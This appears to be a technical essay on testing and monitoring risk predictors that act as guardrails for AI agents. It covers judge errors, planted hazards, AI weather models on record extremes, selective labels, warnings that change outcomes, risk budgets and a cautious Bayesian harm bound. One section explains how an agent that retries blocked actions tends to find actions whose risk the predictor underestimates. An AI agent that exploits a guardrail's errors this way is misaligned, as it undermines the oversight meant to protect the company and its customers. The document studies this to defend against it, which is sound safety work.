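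Evaluators often use an automated judge, usually another model, to decide which runs ended in harm, and its errors can spoil an estimate even if the sampling is perfect. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. If the judge misses a type of harm, the estimate will be too low. Comparing the estimate with one from plain sampling won't reveal either error when both methods use the same judge, as they did in Angell and colleagues' study. People should read every flagged run and a random sample of the others. Where possible, the judge should be a simple check of the simulation's final state, such as whether the account balances still add up.

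The simulator may also share the predictor's mistakes, especially if the developers trained the predictor on simulated data. If neither accounts for backup failures, the forecast and the reference will agree and both will be too low. The company can test for this with harms that are common enough to count. The year of real operation had 38 losses above $1 million, while the predictor's forecasts implied 20. If the simulator also produces about 20 when it replays the year's actions, it probably shares the predictor's error. A separate team should build the simulator, ideally from engineering records that the predictor's developers didn't use. Even a simulator that produces the right number of $1 million losses could be wrong about $100 million ones.

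### Planted hazards

A planted hazard is a fault that the evaluator adds to the test environment and that occurs with a known probability. For example, the evaluator could program the simulator to draw two independent random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 during each large transfer, and to lose the money if both are 7. The probability of losing the money is then exactly one in a million per transfer. A realistic version would use two rare conditions that the agent could encounter in its work, such as an expired certificate and a duplicated account number.

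The people who estimate the reference probabilities should not know what the evaluator planted. If their estimate for the transfer is far below one in a million, their search has missed a route. In the closest existing example, Yang and colleagues could compare each estimated probability of a word event with one calculated independently. The evaluator can also test the judge by planting harms that are hard to notice.

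Planted hazards can also test the predictor, provided that the description it is given contains enough information to work out the risk. If the system's documents describe both conditions and how often they occur, a good predictor should give a probability near one in a million. If nothing in the description hints at the hazard, a low forecast isn't evidence of a fault.

The planted hazards should vary in type, and some should occur without warning. If the estimation method finds all 20 planted hazards, it could still miss up to 14% of hazards of the same kinds, at 95% confidence. The result provides little evidence about kinds of hazard that the evaluator did not think to plant.

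## How learned predictors have done on rare and unprecedented events

An evaluator can test how a predictor handles a kind of event missing from its training data by withholding a known kind. The evaluator picks a measure of severity and a cutoff, removes every case beyond the cutoff, trains the predictor on the rest, and tests it on the removed cases or similar later ones. The best-documented trials use AI weather models, because researchers have decades of global records and a physics-based model for comparison.

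### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested FourCastNet on tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. FourCastNet is an AI model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step. They measured a storm's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone, from the training data for 1979 to 2015. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

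The deletion removed a quarter of the data, which could harm any model, so the researchers also trained a control version with the same amount of data removed but every strong cyclone kept. They trained two more versions, each without the strong cyclones of just one ocean. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, which took about 700 GPU-days in total.

| Deleted from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
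|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | All storms strengthened; as good as the full version for 3 of 13 |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | All storms strengthened, but forecasts were worse than the full version's |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the full and control versions showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts, from five separately trained copies and 51 slightly different starting conditions. In every one, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. When the researchers started this version from a storm already stronger than the cutoff, it forecast weakening.

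The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others for global weather, for Category 1 and 2 storms, and even for the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the problem did not show up in ordinary scores.

The one-ocean versions did better because they could learn from similar storms elsewhere. All the training sets also included storms outside the tropics, which often have equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because those storms get their energy from a different physical process. Severe events in the training data seem to help only if they have the same mechanism as the event being predicted, wherever they happened.

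Sun and colleagues tested only storms that became extreme, so even a good forecaster would tend to underestimate their strength. That can't explain the gap between versions, since the control version was tested on the same storms. But the deletion may have wrongly taught the model that storms tend to stall just above the 988 cutoff, because storms there stayed in the training data only if they did not cross it within the next 12 hours. A real record that happens to lack extreme storms would contain fewer examples of apparent stalling, so this test is somewhat harsher than real use.

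### Waiting for new records

An easier test is to leave the training data unchanged and evaluate the model on records set after the training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The study used every case in 2020 in which the weather at a point on land passed the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

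The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, especially for forecasts up to a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

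Two groups disputed this in October 2026. Wessel and colleagues pointed out that these AI models give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error, so they estimate the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40. The best forecast by squared error is 39, which is below the record despite a 50% chance of breaking it. An evaluator who looks only at the days that reached 42 will find the forecast three degrees too low every time.

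This explains why single AI forecasts fall short on record days, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. A physical run that gave 36 or 42 at random would have an average squared error of 18 on the days that reached 42, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information or a tendency to forecast higher temperatures.

Part of HRES's advantage may have come from the choice of reference data. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the models had trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) scored all the models against each dataset in turn. In forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three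 when scored against the operational analysis. For record winds, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

Other work also suggests that single AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than their raw values show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) judged forecasts by that information and found that AI models did better than physics-based ones on record-breaking events. But people who use the raw values can still miss extremes. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), AI models forecasting 10 to 15 days ahead generally predicted fewer of the heat extremes that occurred than ECMWF's model did, largely because they smoothed out the peaks.

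### When AI models forecast probabilities

A consequence predictor returns probabilities, so the newer AI weather models that produce many possible outcomes are a closer comparison. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on 2022 temperatures. For record heat three days ahead, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than those of ECMWF's 50-run ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every run from WeatherNext 2, one of the two AI models.

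The gap was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, whose measurements neither AI model had trained on directly. There, 62–63% of records were hotter than every ECMWF run, and 50–52% were hotter than every run of the AI models, so even the AI models gave no warning of about half the records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI weather ensembles on thresholds beyond the old records, measuring the distance past each record in standard deviations of that place's past monthly extremes. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble when the threshold was the old record, and 55–62% better when it was two standard deviations higher. But only 28 cases of heat passed the higher threshold, and neighboring cases may have belonged to the same heatwave.

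The large improvement at that threshold also doesn't mean that the AI models' probabilities were right. The occurrence ratio was about 0.12 for ECMWF's ensemble, so it forecast about eight times as many such cases as occurred. The AI models' ratios ranged from 0.4 to 1.6. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble, so its better overall score came from giving less probability to extreme heat that never arrived, which is useful, rather than from better predicting the extreme heat that did occur.

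ECMWF's ensemble erred in opposite directions in the two studies. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, but they used a finer grid, a different reference and a lower threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI models' advantage may come from a mismatch between ECMWF's model and ERA5.

The results for wind were worse. When forecasting ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted winds two standard deviations beyond the record about five times as often as they occurred, and a small version of GenCast predicted them nearly seven times as often.

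These successes are compatible with the cyclone experiment, because weather that breaks a local record may still have close matches elsewhere in a model's global training data. Record heat in Brussels may resemble ordinary heat in Madrid, just as a Pacific cyclone resembles an Atlantic one. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation beyond the training data.

### Location, strength and frequency

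A model can predict one aspect of an extreme event well and another badly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual location than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's average error stayed below 10%. The spread of the AI forecasts was also miscalibrated.

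These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common, but its peak strength is rare. A consequence predictor could similarly be good at identifying which systems a server change will affect but poor at estimating how much damage the change will do.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen to generate rainstorms over southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the model the beginning of each and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's true duration and peak rainfall.

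For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain. Its median forecast for the next 24 hours in two Houston watersheds was 268 millimeters, compared with a reference value of 168, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460. Because the model was also instructed to generate an extreme storm, the test shows that it can produce severe storms on request, but not that it would give them the right probability. Tsao and colleagues say the frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

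### Safety predictions for robots

A robot's predictor often has to work from camera images, without a physical model of the surroundings. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents a way to estimate the probability that a robot will still be safe a set number of steps later, such as whether a racing car will still be on its track. The method was tested on two simulated tasks and on small physical cars. Over long horizons, predictors that first forecast the future with a world model did better than those that estimated safety directly from images.

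They also bound the error with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on past cases to limit the likely error on a new one. Their method sorts held-out cases by predicted probability into equal-sized bins, repeatedly draws random samples from each bin, and records the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were safe. The 95% confidence bound is the value that about 95% of these gaps don't exceed.

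This bound can be badly misleading for rare failures. Suppose a bin has 1,000 cases, the predictor gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and none fails. Every sample from the bin has no failures, so every gap is 1 in 10,000. The bound is therefore also 1 in 10,000, and the interval for the chance of failure runs from zero to 2 in 10,000. But by the rule of three, 1,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which is 15 times higher. Mao and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the fixed set of binned cases, and resampling a set with no failures can't show how often failures occur outside it.

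Even when a bin contains failures, the bound applies to the bin's average, so a few very dangerous situations could be hidden among hundreds of safe ones. The bound is also an absolute difference in probability. An error of 0.02 is small for a forecast of 30%, but for a forecast of one in 10,000 it would allow a true risk 200 times higher.

The method also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Mao and colleagues expect that in unfamiliar situations the predictor will become less certain and its intervals will widen. The cyclone experiment is a reason not to rely on this, because FourCastNet gave no sign that its forecasts for Hurricane Lee were wrong.

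The same concern applies to uncertainty-aware latent safety filters. A latent safety filter checks a robot's planned actions inside a learned world model, which represents camera images in compressed form. An uncertainty-aware filter also treats the world model's uncertainty as a hazard. One way to measure that uncertainty is to train several copies of the model and see how much they disagree. This can catch some unfamiliar situations, but the copies can also make the same mistake, as when five copies of FourCastNet all forecast that Lee would weaken.

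### Video models that repeat one outcome

Some developers hope to use video-generating world models as simulators for testing robots and driverless cars. Such a simulator needs to produce each outcome about as often as it would really happen. *Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) describes a test of this by Odyssey, a company that builds world models. The test uses nine scenes with known odds, including a die roll, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pins. Six video models each generated 32 videos per scene. A language model labeled the outcome of each video, and its labels matched those of human judges about 93% of the time.

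Most combinations of model and scene were significantly miscalibrated, usually because the model produced a few outcomes far too often. In the most extreme case, the die landed on the same number in every video from Google's Veo 3.1. Lowering a setting that controls how closely a video follows its instructions made the outcomes more varied but also made more of the videos physically incoherent.

A simulator like this could make an agent look much safer than it is. If an evaluator ran 300,000 simulations and saw no harm, the rule of three would put an upper bound only on the chance of harm in the simulator. When the simulator always picks the most likely continuation of a scene, more runs add almost no information.

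CaliBench can detect this kind of collapse, but 32 videos are too few to test rare outcomes. On a European roulette wheel, the ball lands on green once in 37 spins on average, so even a perfect model would produce no green in 42% of 32-video tests.

### Forecasts for an agent's actions

The consequence predictor for an AI agent will often be a language model. Evaluators can test such a model's forecasts of public events, but this provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Suppose a model gives 200 questions a probability below 5%, with an average of 2%. If it is calibrated, about four of the events should happen, and anywhere from one to eight would be unsurprising. If its forecasts were half the true probabilities, the count would still fall in that range 59% of the time. A model that answers in whole percentages can't give a nonzero probability below 1%, which is 100,000 times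 higher than a guardrail threshold of one in ten million.

The company would learn more from a withheld-extreme test. In the earlier example, 26 of its 38 losses above $1 million came from server changes, but the forecasts implied only 5. The company could retrain the predictor without those losses and see what it forecasts for the server changes that caused them. It should also delete the harmless server changes of the same kinds. Otherwise the training data would contain many of these risky changes but no large losses from them, and the predictor would learn that such changes are safe.

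If the retrained predictor's forecasts still add up to about 5, it has probably learned something from other losses that carries over to this kind, as FourCastNet did between oceans. If they add up to 0.5, they are about 50 times too low for a kind of loss the predictor has no record of, and the company would have good reason to distrust its low forecasts for kinds of loss that have never happened.

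This test is hard to run on a predictor built from a large language model, because the model's original training text probably includes accounts of similar server failures. Retraining the whole model without them would usually be too expensive. The company could instead use incidents that happened after the model's training ended, if they differ enough from earlier ones.

Weather forecasters can also compare an AI model with one based on physical laws, which still hold in record-breaking weather. No comparable equations describe how a company's software, staff and customers will respond to an agent's action. A simulator built from engineering records can provide a second estimate, but only for the failures its builders included.

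The evidence therefore supports relying on a predictor for the kinds and sizes of harm it has passed tests on, including in new settings where the harm arises in the same way. It doesn't support approving an action just because the predictor gives a tiny probability to a catastrophe unlike anything in its training data. Multiplying every such forecast by a safety factor would not solve the problem, because the cyclone models' forecasts were too low, StormGen's were too high, and a factor the company measured on server failures might be far too small for an attack on its payment system.

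## How using the predictor distorts the evidence about it

Most tests of a predictor compare its forecasts with what happened. Once a guardrail acts on those forecasts, it affects which actions run and so which outcomes can be observed. Agents adapt their proposals to the guardrail, and people take more care and look harder for losses where it has warned them. These effects can make the predictor look better or worse than it is.

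### Blocked actions have no outcomes

The company's table of losses left out the actions that its guardrail blocked. If there were 5,000 of them, they would make up the whole "warning" row of a contingency table like Finley's, but nobody could divide them into hits and false alarms. The other row would contain only actions that the predictor rated safe enough to run.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime, which is what a risk-assessment tool is meant to predict.

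The missing outcomes can make a worse predictor look like an improvement. Suppose agents propose 100 harmful actions and the current predictor stops 90. A new predictor would stop 75 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10, so it would let 20 through, twice as many as the current one. But the company's record contains only the harms from the 10 actions that the current predictor let through. The new predictor would have stopped 5 of those, so it appears to halve the harm.

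Retraining on released actions alone can also go wrong. If the guardrail has blocked every dangerous deletion, the record contains only safe ones, and a predictor trained on it may treat deletions as harmless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the resulting error can be as large as the model's permitted range allows. Put in terms of loans, their example has two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model's one parameter can only favour the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of applicants. With complete data, the best setting treats both groups alike. But a lender that starts out favouring the smaller group lends only to them, sees them all repay, and retrains the model to favour them as strongly as the parameter allows. If the parameter's maximum is 5, the model then gives everyone else a 0.7% chance of repaying.

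The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail here. With a fixed threshold, some kinds of action never run, so there are no outcomes to reweight. If people can overrule the guardrail, the few flagged actions that do run may be unusually safe, perhaps because a reviewer phoned the supplier and didn't record the call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such unrecorded information can leave only a range of possible answers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) suggests using differences between reviewers. If the company assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient reviewer will release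 some actions that a strict one would have blocked.

The company can also replay blocked actions in an isolated copy of its systems, once it has checked that simulator against real losses.

The company can release a random sample of blocked actions whose possible harm has a firm limit. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 were payments of less than $20,000, and the company releases a random tenth of them. The forecasts for these 200 payments imply 20 losses above $10,000, but only 8 occur. The occurrence ratio is 0.4, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the predictor's forecasts were too high for these payments. Each released payment represents ten, so about 80 of the 2,000 would have caused such a loss and the rest were false alarms. The eight losses cost at most $160,000. This experiment provides little evidence about the blocked server changes, which the company can't release at random because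 nothing limits the damage.

For some blocked actions, the company may have only upper and lower bounds on the chance of a catastrophe. Valdrighi and colleagues train on a worst-case estimate for the unobserved cases, and in a lending simulation this worked almost as well as training with complete data. However, the bounds need to be fairly tight. If the company knows only that each of 3,000 blocked actions had between a 0% and 1% chance of a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes the guardrail prevented could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

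### Searching finds the risks the predictor underestimates

Some guardrails let an agent revise a blocked action and try again. SafePred also explains the predicted risk. An agent that keeps trying will tend to find both safe actions and actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

Consider a predictor whose errors are as likely to be too high as too low. An agent has many possible ways to complete a task. Their true risks centre on one in 1,000, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. The predictor's errors have the same spread. The agent picks the action with the lowest forecast, with these typical results:

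| Candidates | Lowest forecast | True risk of that action | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 14 |

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula for this effect when the true values and the errors follow bell curves. The average error in the winner's favour is

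(1 − h²)σκ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 candidates κ is 3.24, so the error is 0.5 × 0.707 × 3.24, or 1.15 orders of magnitude.

If the guardrail's threshold were one in 100,000, a single candidate would pass about 0.2% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes, but only a 3% chance that any of them is truly below the threshold.

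*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse", and distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating its value. The agent's choice in the table is sensible, since the chosen action is safer than average. But the guardrail compares the action's predicted probability, which is wrong, with a fixed threshold.

Hu and Tang measured a similar effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. The final scores overstated accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

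The candidates were similar, so they shared roughly half of the noise in their scores. Shared errors don't affect which candidate scores best, so if half the variance of the predictor's errors were shared in the example above, the underestimate from searching 1,000 candidates would fall from a factor of 14 to 4.6. But if the shared error makes every forecast too low, choosing a different candidate won't avoid it.

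One remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average for the candidates. In the example, halving the distance to the average on a log scale would raise the lowest forecast from one in 196,000 to one in 14,000. When Hu and Tang shrank the winners' scores like this, the average error with 16 test items fell from 5.0 points to within 0.6. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the candidates really differ, which is hard to estimate for catastrophes.

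Another approach is to penalize uncertainty. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes planning methods that do this to stop an agent from exploiting its model's errors. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain, and MOReL penalizes leaving the situations covered by the model's training data. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the forecast is wrong, which was not the case for FourCastNet.

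The company could also check the chosen action with a separate predictor or simulator that played no part in the search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. But if the agent can try again whenever an action fails this check, the check becomes part of the search.

The company should record how many attempts preceded each action, to find out whether searching is causing errors. In its reliability table, the 900,000 actions rated safest led to 17 losses above $1 million, when the forecasts implied 5. Suppose 800,000 of these were first attempts, which led to 5 losses when the forecasts implied 4.4, and the other 100,000 followed earlier rejections and led to 12 losses when the forecasts implied 0.6. The forecasts would then be about right for first attempts and 20 times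 too low for the rest.

### Warnings change what happens

The company's predictor might also warn staff about actions that are risky but still below the guardrail's threshold. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 such actions a 5% chance of loss, which implies 50 losses. Staff respond by making backups and checking account numbers, which prevents four in five of these losses, so only 10 occur. The forecasts look five times too high. If the developers divide them by five, the warnings stop, staff take no precautions, and the next 1,000 such actions cause 50 losses.

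*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When the model forecasts a high risk, doctors give fluids and drugs, and if these work, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve this, because most of those who remain had low forecasts.

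Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions in this category. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made accurate economic forecasts impossible, but later scholars showed that a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with it. In the company's case, staff might take more care when the forecast q is higher, so that the risk is 5%/(1 + 40q). A forecast of 2.5% would then lead to a risk of 2.5%.

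A warning level breaks this continuity. If staff take precautions only when the forecast is 3% or more, every forecast from 3% up leads to a true risk of 1% and every lower forecast leads to a true risk of 5%, so no forecast is correct. Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, it may be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that such predictions can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

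The best remedy is for the company to ask the predictor for two probabilities, one for the action with the usual precautions and one for the action without them, and to record which precautions staff took. For low-stakes actions, the company can also withhold a random share of the warnings and compare the results.

Bengio and colleagues similarly have the predictor estimate what would follow if the system released a given forecast. If several forecasts would each come true once released, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. The design also keeps outcomes observed after deployment out of the current training run, so that training can't reward a predictor for influencing them. Those outcomes can enter a later training set, but it would still contain only the outcomes that the guardrail allowed and people noticed.

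### Warnings change what people notice

The US National Weather Service began checking its local warnings of severe storms against reports in 1979. In *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, Hales (1987) found 86% more severe thunderstorm reports in the next four years than in the four years to 1979. Reports increased by 209% in Ohio, where offices trained spotters and made follow-up calls, but did not increase in Mississippi.

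In 1983, the Oklahoma City office began to search for damage after storms, but contacted only the counties it had warned. Its false-alarm ratio fell from 80% to 51% in a year, although it issued about as many county warnings as before. The share of events it had warned of rose from 51% to 73%. These figures imply that recorded events with a warning rose from about 131 to 364, while those without one rose only from 127 to 135. Hales attributes part of the office's improvement over the decade to better science and technology, but a search limited to warned counties can add hits to the record but not misses.

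Unreported events can distort scores even without such a search. In *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*, Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2019) estimate that people reported about 45% of tornadoes in the central United States between 1975 and 2016, but over 90% of those near large cities. They conclude that official statistics overestimate both the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of and the share of warnings that were false.

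Hales proposed scoring warnings only on significant events, such as strong tornadoes, because people are less likely to overlook them. But meteorologists rate a tornado by the damage it leaves, and a strong one that crosses empty fields may leave little. In *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (2022), Potvin and colleagues estimate that tornadoes capable of significant damage were about three times as common as the record shows. By their estimate, the record is less complete for strong tornadoes than for tornadoes overall.

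A company could easily make Oklahoma City's mistake. Suppose 40 losses follow actions that the predictor flagged and 60 follow actions it didn't. If accountants find all 40 of the first group but only 30 of the second, the predictor will appear to have caught 57% of the losses (40 of 70), when it caught 40%. The accountants should investigate a random sample of unflagged actions as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If losses are rare, this sample will probably contain none, so the company can also plant false entries in test accounts and count how many the accountants find.

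### Small risks add up

Actions that each pass the guardrail can still add up to more risk than the company will accept. The predictor's probabilities of a loss above $100 million add up to 0.2 across the year's released actions. If the company's directors will accept no more than a 1% chance of such a loss in a year, that total is 20 times their limit.

Bengio and colleagues state that even with a perfect predictor, developers must separately check or assume that the whole deployment stays within its limit. Developers also have to establish how the increases in risk from individual outputs combine. If the increases in log-odds add, 1,000 outputs that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 would raise a one-in-ten-million risk to about one in 450. To keep the total risk from more than doubling, each output could raise the log-odds by at most about 0.0007.

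A risk budget sets a limit on total forecast risk and deducts each released action's forecast from it. With a budget of 0.01 for losses above $100 million, the company would use up the budget after about 50,000 actions, or 18 days. It would then have to make actions safer, refer them to people or stop. Bengio and colleagues leave open when such a budget should reset. If every task started with a new budget of one in 10,000, the risk from 10,000 tasks could add up to one expected loss.

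A budget based on forecasts is only as accurate as those forecasts. In the company's reliability table, the riskiest 30,000 actions caused only 11 of the 38 actual losses above $1 million, although the forecasts implied that they would account for half of such losses and that blocking them would halve the risk.

Independent errors mostly cancel out when many forecasts are added together. If each of 10,000 equal forecasts is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low, their sum will usually be within 1% of the truth. But if one mistaken assumption makes every forecast 50% too low, the sum will also be 50% too low. The company should test the budget against errors that could affect many forecasts at once, for instance by recalculating it as if every server-change forecast were five times higher.

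Outcomes can also be correlated. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, there is about a 1% chance of losing at least $1 million. If a single software fault would cause them all, there is a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1 billion. Both cases have the same expected loss, so they use the same amount of the budget. The company needs a separate limit on how many actions can depend on one component at the same time.

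### A monitoring routine

Besides the forecast and the predictor's version, the company should log the following for every proposed action, including those that never ran:

- the guardrail's threshold and the agent's version;
- the number of earlier attempts at the same task;
- whether the guardrail blocked the action, and who overruled it and why;
- who saw the forecast and what precautions they took;
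- how thoroughly anyone looked for a loss, and what they found by the end of the horizon.

The share of actions that the guardrail blocks is the first thing to watch, because it can be measured without knowing any outcomes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that alert rates for three conditions rose gradually over the years at one hospital, although the models' AUROC and the number of cases stayed similar. A second hospital had no such rise, so a company should track the share separately for each customer or site. A fall in the share could mean that agents have become safer, or that they have become better at finding actions the predictor underestimates.

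The company can recalculate its occurrence ratios each quarter. The predictions imply about 500 losses above $10,000 per quarter, and an actual count more than about 9% above or below that would be unlikely by chance. They imply only 5 losses above $1 million, so the company should use a sequential test for those. Feng and colleagues developed a related method for medical models, which accumulates evidence of a decline and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They also examined how too much trust in a model can delay the alarm. The company should retest sooner if it has a loss above $1 million from a new cause.

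Some changes require new tests even if the predictor stays the same. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that detection, false alarms and average warning time all fell when the National Weather Service shortened its standard tornado warnings in 2012 and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Judged by the false-alarm ratio alone, the warnings would have seemed to improve. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, modelling the common practice of muting repeat alerts cut the model's AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

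| Change | Results that no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New version of the predictor | All calibration and tail tests, unless the company can justify carrying evidence over |
| New agent, or more attempts allowed | Calibration of released actions, because the agent may search more effectively |
| New threshold | Hit and false-alarm rates, and the total risk of released actions |
| New response to warnings | Occurrence ratios for the actions that trigger them |
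| New way of finding or counting losses | Any comparison of loss counts before and after the change |
| New tools, permissions or type of customer | Tests and simulations of the actions affected |

Where possible, the company should run the old and new arrangements side by side for a while. For example, if accountants apply both counting rules to the same quarter's losses, the company can tell how much of a change in the occurrence ratio comes from the new rule.

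## What proofs can add, and when to accept a predictor

The company will soon learn a lot about $10,000 losses from monitoring, but it may take decades to learn much about $100 million ones. Two mathematical results can partly substitute for the missing data. One gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, using the most pessimistic hypothesis that still fits the evidence, and the other gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Both need assumptions that testing can't confirm, so the company also needs a rule for deciding which forecasts to act on.

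### Using the most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the first result with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could give a figure lower than that member's estimate, but taking the highest estimate can't.

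Real theories are not equally plausible. A Bayesian predictor gives each theory a prior weight and updates it with each new observation. The updated weights, which add up to 1, are the posterior weights. The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept.

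If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time.

The proof resembles the argument for e-values in sequential testing. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior weight never rises on average, so the reciprocal is unlikely to become very large. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. Otherwise, the weight stays above α, so the method keeps the true theory, and the highest probability that any kept theory assigns is at least the true probability.

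Suppose three theories about a server change remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of a $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faults occur independently | 90% | 1 in 10 million |
| Some faults share a cause | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The backups are corrupt | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |

The weighted average is about one in 90,000. If α is 1%, the method drops the third theory and the bound is one in 100,000, slightly below the average. If α is 0.05%, it keeps all three and the bound is one in 100.

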